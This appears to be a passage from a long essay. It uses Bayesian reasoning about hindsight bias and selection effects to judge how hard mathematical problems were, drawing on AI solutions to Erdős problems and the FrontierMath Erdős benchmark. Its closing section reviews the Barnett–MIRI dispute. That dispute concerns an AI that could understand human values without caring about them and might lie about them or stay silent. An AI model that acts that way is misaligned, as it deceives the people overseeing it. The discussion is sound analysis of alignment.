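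Experts had more trouble saying what the wrong turn was. In the discussion on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao first wrote that earlier authors had begun by moving the problem into a continuous setting, while the AI stayed with whole numbers. Another participant objected that the main earlier arguments weren't continuous and, if anything, had been too discrete. Tao then revised his account, writing that the earlier work had tracked only a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new method used all the prime factors. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives another account, in which people had started by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability.

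Tao's revised account is the most convincing because anyone can check it against the old papers. But the disagreement is a reason to be careful about using such explanations as evidence. People who know the solution can easily agree that everyone else took a wrong approach before they have established where it diverged from the right one.

Tao also changed his view of the AI's success. He had at first called the model "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. Then Arb Research, a research firm, sent him the results of ten new runs of the same model, which it had asked not to search the internet. Eight runs ended with a claimed proof, most in under an hour, and almost all ten used some kind of random chain. Tao concluded that there were several natural ways to solve the problem. He had a better reason for this change of view, because a measured success rate doesn't depend on how easy the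 problem felt. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The rate is also for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, so it doesn't show how often a number theorist would have succeeded in 2016.

Whether a shared mental block is part of a problem's difficulty depends on the solver. For a typical specialist of the time, the habits that specialists shared made the problem hard. It was much easier for someone who started from the theory of chains and sets, and the tools for the short route had existed for decades. It would be a mistake to call the problem easy or hard for everyone based on only one of these solvers.

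Failed attempts are also weaker evidence of difficulty when people share the same block. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of success, all ten will fail only about 11% of the time, so ten failures suggest that the problem is harder than that. But if all ten begin with the same unworkable step, they will all fail even if another approach is easy, so their ten failures are hardly more informative than one. An assessor should therefore count the different approaches tried as well as the people who tried them.

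A reputation for difficulty can make a problem harder to solve. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier. Epoch had also seen models identify a problem as open and stop trying to solve it. People may do the same, in which case a problem's reputation helps keep it unsolved.

A result that was easier than expected can still matter. Alexeev and colleagues used the method to prove another 1966 conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi and settle two more open questions about primitive sets. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics so far, called this result "reasonably interesting."

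### Hardy's forecast of 1921

The 1896 proofs of the prime number theorem used complex analysis. Because the theorem is about whole numbers, mathematicians wondered whether it also had an "elementary" proof, meaning one that avoids complex analysis but isn't necessarily simple.

In a 1921 lecture in Copenhagen, printed in a Danish journal in 1922, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy said that the prime number theorem is roughly equivalent to a statement about a function in complex analysis. He thought an elementary proof, one that didn't fundamentally depend on complex analysis, was "extraordinarily unlikely." He added that it is rash to say a theorem can't be proved in a particular way. But if anyone found an elementary proof, he said, it would show that mathematicians were wrong about which theorems "lie deep," and it would be time to cast the books aside and rewrite the theory.

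Hardy's lecture contains two forecasts, one about whether an elementary proof of the prime number theorem would appear and one about what would follow if it did. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found an elementary proof in 1948. Hardy had died the year before, so the proof could not have affected his memory of what he had expected.

The elementary proof of the prime number theorem caused a sensation. Selberg received the Fields Medal in 1950, partly for this work, and Erdős received the Cole Prize in 1952, although a referee for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* had recommended against publishing Erdős's paper, which then appeared elsewhere. But the elementary methods gave weaker estimates of the theorem's error than complex analysis did, and number theorists went on using complex analysis.

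So Hardy was wrong about both the proof and what it would mean. His mistake doesn't show that the proof was easy, since it came 52 years after the first proofs of the theorem and took two of the best number theorists of the century. Hardy had given good reasons for thinking such a proof very unlikely, and a single success can't show whether he badly misjudged the odds or something unlikely happened. The theorem had been proved 25 years before he spoke, so his forecast was only about one method of proving it.

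The letters that Goldfeld collected also show that expert opinions can be unreliable when credit is at stake. In March 1948 Selberg found a formula that eventually led to a proof of the theorem. When Erdős began working with it in July, Selberg said he doubted that it was strong enough and mentioned a counterexample. Fifty years later he admitted in a letter that the example had lacked an important property, that he had neglected to say so, and that he had been trying to throw Erdős off the track. Anyone who found only the July 1948 remark would take it as a leading expert's honest estimate of difficulty.

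Erdős proved a result about the gaps between primes within days, and Selberg used it to complete the proof on 18 July. That September, while the two were arguing over publication, Erdős wrote that he would have finished the proof "on the spot" if Selberg had told him about one more equation. He may have been right, but by then he knew this was the equation he had been missing, and he had a reason to make the remaining step sound easy.

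### How proofs become simple

Students seldom learn the first proof of a theorem. Edmund Landau and Norbert Wiener simplified the proof of the prime number theorem in the decades after 1896, and in 1980 Donald Newman found a very short one that still uses complex analysis. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota used this theorem to illustrate how mathematicians keep simplifying a proof until the result seems almost trivial. Similarly, the historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science textbooks present earlier work as a series of steps towards the current view, which hides the questions and standards that people had at the time.

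Problem 1196 went through this process in weeks. Lichtman described the model's original text as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a May 2026 post on the blog What's new, Tao called the technique very natural "in retrospect" and noted in the same sentence that earlier literature had never explicitly used it. This is a fair way to describe a solution because it separates the later impression from the historical fact.

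The same paper contains a shorter proof of a conjecture about the primes, which Lichtman had proved in his doctoral work. A student who reads only the new proof may wonder why the problem was hard enough for a doctorate. To judge its difficulty, the student should look at Lichtman's original proof and the attempts before it, since the shorter proof uses a method that Lichtman didn't have.

A surprisingly short proof can still be a reason to lower an estimate of difficulty. Bloom, who sits on Epoch's editorial board, writes in its published commentary that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty, and have often discovered this when someone found an elegant and simple proof. He expects he may have to adjust his view of some problems in Epoch's set for this reason. If people had estimated that any proof would need hundreds of pages of new theory, a three-page proof shows they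 were wrong about the length. But a short proof can still be very hard to find, like the solution to the nine-dot puzzle. Bloom would be justified in lowering his estimate because of what a proof needed, but much less so because he could follow it quickly.

Another member of the board, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, calls the problems' open status a "strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. The signal is honest because nobody can fake it. Its strength depends on how many people tried, and in how many different ways.

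### The AI effect and the results of 2026

When a computer masters a task such as chess, people often stop treating the task as a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. It resembles hindsight bias, but it isn't always a mistake. If a program wins at chess by searching millions of positions, then winning requires less general intelligence than many people had assumed. It would still be wrong to conclude that chess was never hard for people.

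One reader expressed this kind of doubt in a comment under Epoch's announcement of the hypergraph solution. The reader compared GPT-5.4 Pro to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The comparison implies that Barreto and Price kept prompting until the model produced what they wanted. That was a reasonable suspicion about one conversation, but it is much less plausible now that three other models have solved the problem in Epoch's standard test.

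The strongest case from the first half of 2026 is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjectured limit, but in May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from a distant part of number theory. Neither Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, nor Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto treated the problem as easier because a machine had solved it. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation." Tsimerman called the result really impressive and the construction "definitely" intimidating.

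Part of this problem's difficulty may have come from another shared expectation, that the conjecture was true. People who believe a conjecture spend more time trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample. The model's success suggests that only part of the 80 years of work on the problem went into looking for a counterexample, though it doesn't show that the counterexample was easy to find.

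In the July commentary, Bloom wrote that AI's progress so far had come from existing ideas and techniques, often combined in creative and unexpected ways, and he gave the unit distance result as an example of a valuable new connection. He considered it an open question whether AI could invent new techniques. This doesn't contradict Gowers, since a proof can combine known tools and still be so hard to find that nobody had managed it. Bloom's view would be an instance of the AI effect only if he had previously said that solving such a problem would be enough.

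Once a proof exists, it is easy to trace each step to something older, so a critic could call almost any solved problem routine. There is a real risk that people will judge the next results this way. Epoch AI says that nobody can know in advance which of its problems require new theory, and that this will become clear only when someone analyses the solutions. Litt likewise thinks that one can tell only afterwards whether a solution did something new or merely scaled up existing ideas. They are right that the method is unknown until somebody finds it. Applying the same analysis to comparable human proofs would show whether the standard is fair. The launch post took this approach when it said that an AI solution which adapts known results in new ways needs no caveat, because much mathematical research does the same.

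Epoch's treatment of two of its more famous problems is also evidence against a general tendency to downgrade whatever AI solves. One problem was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form a particular structure, the Mathieu group M23, which Epoch had rated a major advance at the launch. The other was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Teams that used AI solved both in the summer of 2026, and Epoch kept both in its set but revised how it credited solutions. In August it marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, because the solvers couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several earlier results. The September change gave AI more credit than before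 and didn't alter the problems' ratings.

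## Calculating what a solved problem shows about difficulty

Bloom expects to lower some of his estimates of difficulty if short proofs turn up, and he may be right to. One objection to calling such revisions bias is that mathematicians who learn that a problem was easier than feared should lower their estimate of its difficulty.

A reader made much the same objection in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007). The reader wrote that the outcome of the Gurkha war is a data point, so it is rational to use it. It is rational, as it was with the fifth ball drawn from the urn, as long as nobody mistakes the new estimate for the earlier one.

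One way to tell learning from bias is to ask how much the same evidence would have changed the estimate of someone who had written down their expectations first. Suppose a number theorist writes in January that a problem will probably need a new theory, and in June somebody solves it in three pages with standard tools. The theorist should now think the problem was easier than the note suggested. If the note had said that standard tools would be enough once somebody had the right idea, the proof would give the theorist little reason to change the estimate. A colleague who had the same expectations but wrote nothing down should change their estimate by the same amount as the theorist. If the colleague's estimate changes much more, something other than the proof caused the extra change.

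### Updating with odds

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the size of the change. In its simplest form it uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true.

Suppose a team has two years to solve a problem. Call the problem "easy" if the team has a 90% chance of success, and "hard" if it has a 60% chance. An observer thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, so the odds are 1 to 1. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

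When the team succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds on "easy" become 1.5 to 1 and the observer's belief in "easy" rises from 50% to 60%. The change is small because the team would probably have succeeded either way. If the team's chance of solving a hard problem had been 10%, the ratio would have been 9 and the belief would have risen to 90%.

A failure would have taught the observer more. Its probability was 10% if the problem was easy and 40% if it was hard, so the observer's belief in "easy" would have dropped to 20%. Before the project started, there was a 75% chance that this belief would rise to 60% and a 25% chance that it would fall to 20%, which average out to the original 50%. Someone who confidently expects a success can't expect to learn much from it.

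### Evidence that is already known

The calculation needs the probability of success as it looked before the team succeeded. Usually nobody wrote that number down, and by the time anyone wants it, people already know the team succeeded.

Philosophers know a version of this difficulty as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit slowly turns by slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess, about 43 arcseconds a century, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Yet the usual form of Bayes' theorem seems to give it no weight at all:

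P(theory given evidence) = P(evidence given theory) × P(theory) / P(evidence)

By 1915 everyone was certain of the excess, so its probability was 1 with or without the theory, and the formula leaves P(theory) unchanged. By the same reasoning, a success that everybody has heard of can't change anyone's view of how hard the problem was.

Colin Howson and other defenders of Bayesian reasoning reply that the formula should use the probability a person would have given the evidence if they hadn't known it. A physicist who had never heard of Mercury's excess would have found it unlikely under Newton's theory and likely under Einstein's, so it does support Einstein's. Glymour had already considered this reply and doubted that this probability always has a definite value. If nobody had known about the excess, physics might have developed differently in other ways too, and it isn't clear which differences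 to imagine.

The reply seems right about which number the calculation needs, but for solved problems the more serious trouble is that people are bad at estimating it. Fischhoff asked students for this kind of counterfactual probability in his second experiment, and their answers still leaned towards the reported ending. Yudkowsky reports the same bias in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood study. Participants were told to call a city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood had been above 10%. Of those who knew a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, while only 24% of those who didn't know thought precautions had been necessary.

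Sometimes people left a record of the earlier probability for some other reason, so nobody has to imagine it. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay cites a study by the historian Niall Ferguson, who looked at government bond prices before the First World War. Investors would have paid less for the bonds if they had thought a major war likely. The prices give little sign that they did, though many schoolchildren learn that all of Europe saw the war coming. Bond prices reflect only what investors believed, but learning the outcome later can't change them.

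### How hindsight changes the result

An observer with no such record has to guess both probabilities. Suppose hindsight raises the chance of success on an easy problem from 0.9 to 0.95, and on a hard one from 0.6 to 0.9. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and the observer's belief that the problem was easy reaches only 51%. Success now seems inevitable either way, so it appears to show nothing about difficulty.

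That distortion is severe compared with the one in Fischhoff's first experiment, where learning an outcome about doubled the odds people gave it, on average. Doubling the odds here would raise 0.9 to about 0.95 and 0.6 to 0.75, and belief in "easy" would reach 56%. The observer would still learn slightly less than they should.

The error can also go the other way. An observer astonished by the success may remember giving it a lower chance than they actually did, as some of the Nixon students seem to have done with events that never happened. If the observer recalls giving a team only a 0.3 chance of solving a hard problem, the ratio is 3 and their belief that the problem was easy rises to 75%.

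A solution that seems simple can further raise an observer's belief that the problem was easy. Suppose the observer judges the success correctly, reaches 60%, and then reads the solution and finds it simple. The observer reasons that an easy problem would have a simple-looking solution nine times in ten and a hard one only twice in ten. This second likelihood ratio, 4.5, raises the belief to 87%.

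The figure of two in ten is the weak point in this calculation, because the anagram and puzzle experiments suggest that solutions tend to look simple to people who already know them, whether or not the problem was hard to solve. If a hard problem's solution looks simple eight times in ten, the ratio is only 1.125 and the probability that the problem was easy rises to 63%.

| What the observer counts | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | Belief in "easy" |
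|---|---|---|---|
| The success, as it looked beforehand | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| The success, after hindsight raises both figures | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| The success, remembered as a bigger surprise than it was | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| The success as it looked beforehand, then felt ease as strong evidence | 0.90 for felt ease | 0.20 for felt ease | 87% |
| The success as it looked beforehand, then felt ease as weak evidence | 0.90 for felt ease | 0.80 for felt ease | 63% |

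So hindsight can help either side of an argument about difficulty. People who say that a success proves nothing may have raised both probabilities without noticing, while those who say it proves the problem was easy may be treating how simple the solution looks as evidence. The two mistakes don't cancel out, since an observer who makes both, using the figures in the second and fourth rows, ends up at 83%.

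Nobody has measured how often the solutions of hard research problems look simple, so 0.8 is a guess, and it is probably too high for very long proofs.

An 87% belief in "easy" can be justified. Suppose the team's logbook shows that it finished in two months. If a team has a 30% chance of finishing that quickly on an easy problem and a 5% chance on a hard one, the ratio is 6, and belief in "easy" should rise from 50% to 86%. This is almost the same as the earlier figure, but it is based on a recorded completion date.

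### Why solved parts tend to be the easier ones

The calculation so far concerns one problem, but people usually want to know about the ones that remain. To judge those from the solved problems, they need to know how the solved ones came to be solved. If people solve easy problems first, this selection effect makes the solved problems an unrepresentative sample, and their difficulty is a poor guide to that of the rest.

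A large project with ten parts shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the parts range in difficulty from 1 to 1,000 units of work, such as researcher-months, and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each takes about twice as much work as the one before. Dividing the scale into ten equal steps and taking the middle of each gives 1.4, 2.8, 5.6, 11, 22, 45, 89, 178, 355 and 708 units, about 1,418 in total.

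Suppose the researchers solve the six easiest parts. They have finished 60% of the parts but only about 6% of the work, or 88 units. A seventh part brings them to 12.5%, an eighth to 25% and a ninth to 50%, so the last part takes half of the total work.

If the first six of ten parts took five years, someone who counts parts will expect the other four to take a little over three years. But at the same rate of work, those four parts would take about 75 years.

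This example depends on its assumptions, and a critic could fairly reject any of them for a particular project:

- **The range of difficulty.** If the parts run only from 1 to 10 units, the easiest six make up 33% of the work. Tao's estimate that Erdős problems differ by several orders of magnitude supports a wide range in that case, but other projects may be more uniform.
- **The order.** Researchers sometimes start with the hardest part, because the rest is useless without it. If they solve the six hardest parts first, they have done about 99% of the work. If the order has nothing to do with difficulty, the expected share is 60%.
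- **Shared methods.** A method from one part may help with the others. If solving the sixth part removes nine tenths of the work from the last four, those take 133 units instead of 1,330, and the researchers are already 40% of the way through.
- **A constant rate of work.** If the researchers' capacity doubles every time they finish a part, the parts will fall at roughly even intervals, although each is twice as hard as the last.

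The last assumption matters when tools are improving fast. A steady rate of solutions could mean that the remaining problems are no harder than the solved ones, or that they are much harder but solvers are improving fast enough to keep up. To tell which, one needs to know how much work each solution took as well as when it came.

### Announced successes and unreported failures

Selection also affects which attempts people hear about. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled conditions, in which "successes are announced and failures are not." He adds that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, how much humans helped, or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

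For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presented ten selected results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that each result had reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If failed attempts are included at $2,000 each, a solution costs $4,000 on average when half the attempts succeed, and $200,000 when one in a hundred does.

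Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much information is lost when a company reports that its model succeeded but not how often. Suppose a model solves either 2% or 10% of a certain kind of problem, and a company tries it on 100 of them. The chance of at least one success is about 87% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher, so an announcement that the model "solved an open problem" favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. If the company instead reports that the model solved exactly 2 of the 100, the ratio is about 170 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. A rate as low as 2% is plausible. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that when the model was solving its first Erdős problems, a database of attempts put its real success rate at one to two percent.

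After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators found earlier signs of trouble with the rubber seals that failed. Yudkowsky argues that preventing the disaster without hindsight would have required acting on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. As with an announced proof, the value of a warning that came true depends on how many others there were.

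### A list of problems fixed in advance

The remedy is to choose the problems first and report on all of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test of this kind, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026. Bloom picked the problems he thought most difficult and interesting from 652 open problems on his site. He required that a solution to any of them, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list contains 68 conjectures, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

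The researchers tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931 about sets of whole numbers, but the researchers left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405. It was probably the most newsworthy result of the run, and anyone announcing the successes would surely have opened with it.

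They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five solved conjectures. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 together, or roughly $330 each. But all the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. Anyone who saw only the successful attempts would underestimate the cost of a solution by a factor of more than a hundred.

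The repeated attempts are also good evidence that problems differ widely in difficulty, at least for this model. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. About 7% of all attempts succeeded. If that had been the chance of success on every conjecture, the probability of six successes in six attempts would have been less than one in a million.

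Even careful selection can't guarantee that the problems are independent. Bloom avoided pairs in which solving one problem would immediately solve the other, but seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single new insight might settle all seven, though they would find that surprising. That one insight would then raise the score by about ten percentage points.

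By 29 October, people had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%), according to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 25% isn't a test score, because it counts solutions by anyone with any budget. Many of the 17 came from one release by OpenAI that month. Anyone who had taken the 3% as a sign that further progress on the list would take years was wrong within two months.

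Those 17 solutions are better evidence about difficulty than 17 announced successes from an unknown number of attempts, because nobody could add an easy problem to the list afterwards or drop an unsolved one. They still aren't a random sample of the 68, because the other 51 are probably harder on average, for the same reason as the last four parts of the imaginary project.

OpenAI did report how many problems it had tried for its October release. The company said it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and it grouped the results under 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions, the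 rate is about 6%. The paper also compares the 9% with the 45% rate OpenAI had announced earlier.

Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The release's most striking result in number theory greatly narrows the region where exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could lie, but it did not come from the standard procedure and presumably cost much more. Dividing 372 by 4,000 therefore counts at least one exceptional effort together with ordinary attempts.

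A success rate also depends on how the problems were chosen. First Proof, a project that Tao describes, gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. Expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade on seven of the ten. The contributors had chosen problems with fairly short proofs, and every problem was known to have a solution. FrontierMath Erdős has neither advantage, and the model must also write its proof in Lean, which may require proving standard results that Lean's library lacks. So 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős can both be accurate, even for models released only a few months apart.

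Similar success rates can also come from problems of different difficulty. An earlier system tried all 353 statements from Erdős problems that were then available in a computer-checkable form and settled nine, or 2.5%. That is close to GPT-6 Astra's 3%, but Bloom had picked his problems for being hard, while the earlier system tried every statement that someone had translated. He estimates that before the test began, only three to five of the dozens of AI solutions people had submitted were for Erdős problems of the standard of his list.

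### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

The examples so far assumed that the solver could at least say what "easy" and "hard" meant. But for many open problems, people can't tell whether a solution needs ten years of work or ten thousand. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the difficulty of such problems as log-uniform, which means that each doubling of the total work is equally likely to be the one that brings success.

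Suppose people have put z units of work into a problem without solving it, and there is a probability p that somebody will solve it before the total reaches y. The chance that the solution comes by the time the total reaches some amount x in between is then:

chance of success by x = p × ln(x/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose a problem is still unsolved after 10 researcher-years of work and has a 50% chance of being solved before the total reaches 1,000. One more year has about a 1% chance of solving it, and doubling the total to 20 has a 7.5% chance. Estimated from the 10-year point, the doubling from 500 to 1,000 also has a 7.5% chance of producing the solution, though it takes fifty times as much work.

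The formula also shows how much to learn from failure. Half of the 50% chance lies between 10 and 100 researcher-years, because that is half of the logarithmic range. If 100 researcher-years pass without a solution, the chance of one before 1,000 falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance of one in the next researcher-year is only about 1 in 700. Ninety more researcher-years of failure are therefore a reason to be less hopeful, but they are far from showing that the problem is hopeless.

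The ten-part project follows the same pattern. Its parts are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the total work finishes about one more of them. Epoch's extra attempts gave a roughly similar result. Spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five, or a little under one more for each doubling. But two totals are too few to test a model, and the researchers changed the settings as well as the budget.

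Cotton-Barratt's model is meant for people who know very little, and it is no longer suitable once they know more. If several experts have judged that a problem needs between one and three months, as Brian judged for the hypergraph problem, giving equal weight to every doubling up to a thousand years ignores that judgment. The range also needs limits, because equal weights on infinitely many doublings can't add up to 100%. Someone has to choose p and y, and if they do so after the solution appears, hindsight can distort those numbers as easily as any others.

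The model also treats every unit of work as equally useful. That may hold for a few years of research with stable methods, but a month of work with a 2026 language model is not equivalent to a month with pencil and paper in 1983. When a problem is solved soon after a new tool arrives, the total work so far may be a poor measure of how close people were to a solution.

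## Checking which alignment problems were expected to be hard

Arguments about progress in AI alignment are often about what people predicted. One side remembers warnings that turned out wrong, and the other replies that it never gave them. Their memories are weak evidence, because everyone involved now knows how language models turned out and many have a reputation at stake. Fortunately, they also wrote a great deal beforehand, much of it in dated posts on public blogs.

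### What people warned of before GPT-4

The best-known dispute began in October 2023, when Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now think alignment is easier than they used to. MIRI is a Californian organisation that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. Barnett named Nate Soares, Rob Bensinger and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. His evidence was that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions.

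If an AI system answers moral questions well, that is evidence against the warning that AI will not understand our values. The system could still fit the warning that AI will understand our values but not care, because that warning concerns what a system pursues rather than what it knows.

MIRI's researchers warned many times before GPT-4 that an AI might understand our values without caring about them. In the 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*, Bensinger imagined programmers writing an AI's utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. If they get the rule wrong, he wrote, it will go on driving the AI's actions "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values." The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI built to make people happy may realise that its makers would hate its method, but its goal is happiness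 as the code defines it, not what they meant by it. MIRI's research agenda cites Bostrom for this point and adds that a system able to work out the intended goals "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them."

It is much harder to find anyone at MIRI who wrote that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand people. Barnett agrees, and at the top of his post he asks readers not to interpret it as accusing anyone at MIRI of saying so.

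### Barnett's case

Barnett targeted a claim between those two. MIRI's researchers had also written about the value identification problem of finding a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough to be a safe goal. Solving it requires extracting human values in a form that people can inspect and use. An AI that privately understands those values isn't enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent.

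There is good written evidence that some researchers expected the complexity of human values to make alignment hard. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares called human preferences complex and often contradictory, and wrote that safely extracting them from a model of a human "would be no easy task." Arbital, MIRI's online encyclopedia, listed the complexity of human values as a central difficulty of value identification. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a story about programmers who give an AI a badly specified utility function.

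Barnett's strongest evidence is probably a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out the other things Mickey cared about. He then said that most of the critical work lay in finding a good way for an AI to learn what people value and in making sure that it pursues the resulting objective. So he presented both as serious problems and didn't say that one was much larger. In a later post that Barnett quotes, Soares wrote that he had "long said" that most of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. The 2017 talk doesn't show this, though he may well have said it elsewhere.

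According to Barnett, GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the value identification problem, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected that a successor would soon be an adequate "human value function". He thought that MIRI had treated both identifying human values and making an AI care about them as hard, and that the first now looked easier. He didn't think that being able to give reliable answers would make an AI care about them.

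A year later Barnett reviewed the post, stood by its content and regretted its careless wording. He also restated the argument so that it depended less on what counts as value identification. He wrote that around 2015 many people who worried about AI pictured a system that would follow its goal or instructions rigidly, to a disastrous extreme. But language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This version is better because it compares the behaviour people pictured with how models behave, and checking it doesn't require deciding what a model cares about.

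### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because it meant developers had to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, when getting even something simple in there is hard. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would include them if anyone could build it, but he saw them as no reason to be more hopeful about building it.

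He also said the old texts don't say this at every step because nobody at MIRI had expected anything like GPT-4, so they hadn't worded their explanations to prevent misunderstanding after it appeared. That is plausible, since few people add a disclaimer about an event they don't foresee. But someone who had changed their mind without noticing would say the same thing, so the explanation is weak evidence on its own.

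Soares replied that a value function has to specify what is worth pursuing so well that a powerful AI could pursue it to the limit without ruining something important. He considered this much harder than the fairly easy task of knowing to call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Ordinary people can't write such a specification directly either, he argued, so an AI that matches their moral judgment hasn't solved the problem. Barnett had anticipated part of this objection by pointing to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building and gets her back dead or horribly injured. Yudkowsky wrote there that a finite message could describe all the judgments "you would make", which sounds like an ordinary person's judgment rather than a higher standard.

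Other participants argued over whether GPT-4's answers were useful for building a safe AI. One pointed out that a short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. The advice would be roughly human, but nobody would call the program progress on alignment. Another replied that the stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI that makes the decision. A third objected that good answers to moral questions don't show that the right goal has become easier to instil compared with its rivals, which is what matters. As an AI learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to describe in the AI's terms, including bad ones.

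The same paper by Soares supports both sides. Barnett quotes its remark about extracting preferences, while Soares quotes its abstract, where he warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." Both quotations are accurate, but each gives only part of what Soares thought in 2016.

### How much of the surprise was about values

Bensinger narrowed the dispute by conceding that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general, and that this had changed some of their views.

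An exchange from 2010 fits his account. Somebody wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said and he would try to remember it. People sometimes quote the line as his own. Its defenders say it was about timing, and that the step from English to world control might take only a few decades, as the step from making legal chess moves to beating grandmasters did. On that reading, the remark hasn't been proven wrong yet. But it suggests that Yudkowsky expected language understanding to arrive late, close to the point of danger.

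Suppose that in 2016 an optimist gave a 60% chance that AI would handle ordinary language long before it became dangerous, and a pessimist gave 20%. Suppose both also gave such an AI a 90% chance of answering everyday moral questions well. The optimist then gave a 54% chance that both things would happen and the pessimist 18%, so seeing them happen favours the optimist by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. That ratio comes entirely from their disagreement about the timing of language ability, because they agreed on how likely such an AI was to answer moral questions well.

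If the pessimist had instead given an AI fluent in English only a 30% chance of answering moral questions well, the pessimist's figure for the whole outcome would be 6% and the ratio 9 to 1. Barnett's texts suggest a pessimist somewhat like this one, while Yudkowsky says he was like the other. These numbers are invented, and nobody at MIRI seems to have published real ones, so we can't tell from the texts which pessimist is the closer match.

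Barnett is right that MIRI's researchers described specifying values as a hard and important part of the problem, and they should have conceded this more readily. Stories like the one about the broom poorly describe how language models usually go wrong. But the researchers also warned, years before GPT-4, that an AI might understand human values and not care about them, and GPT-4's good answers are little evidence against that.

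### A prediction about predictive training

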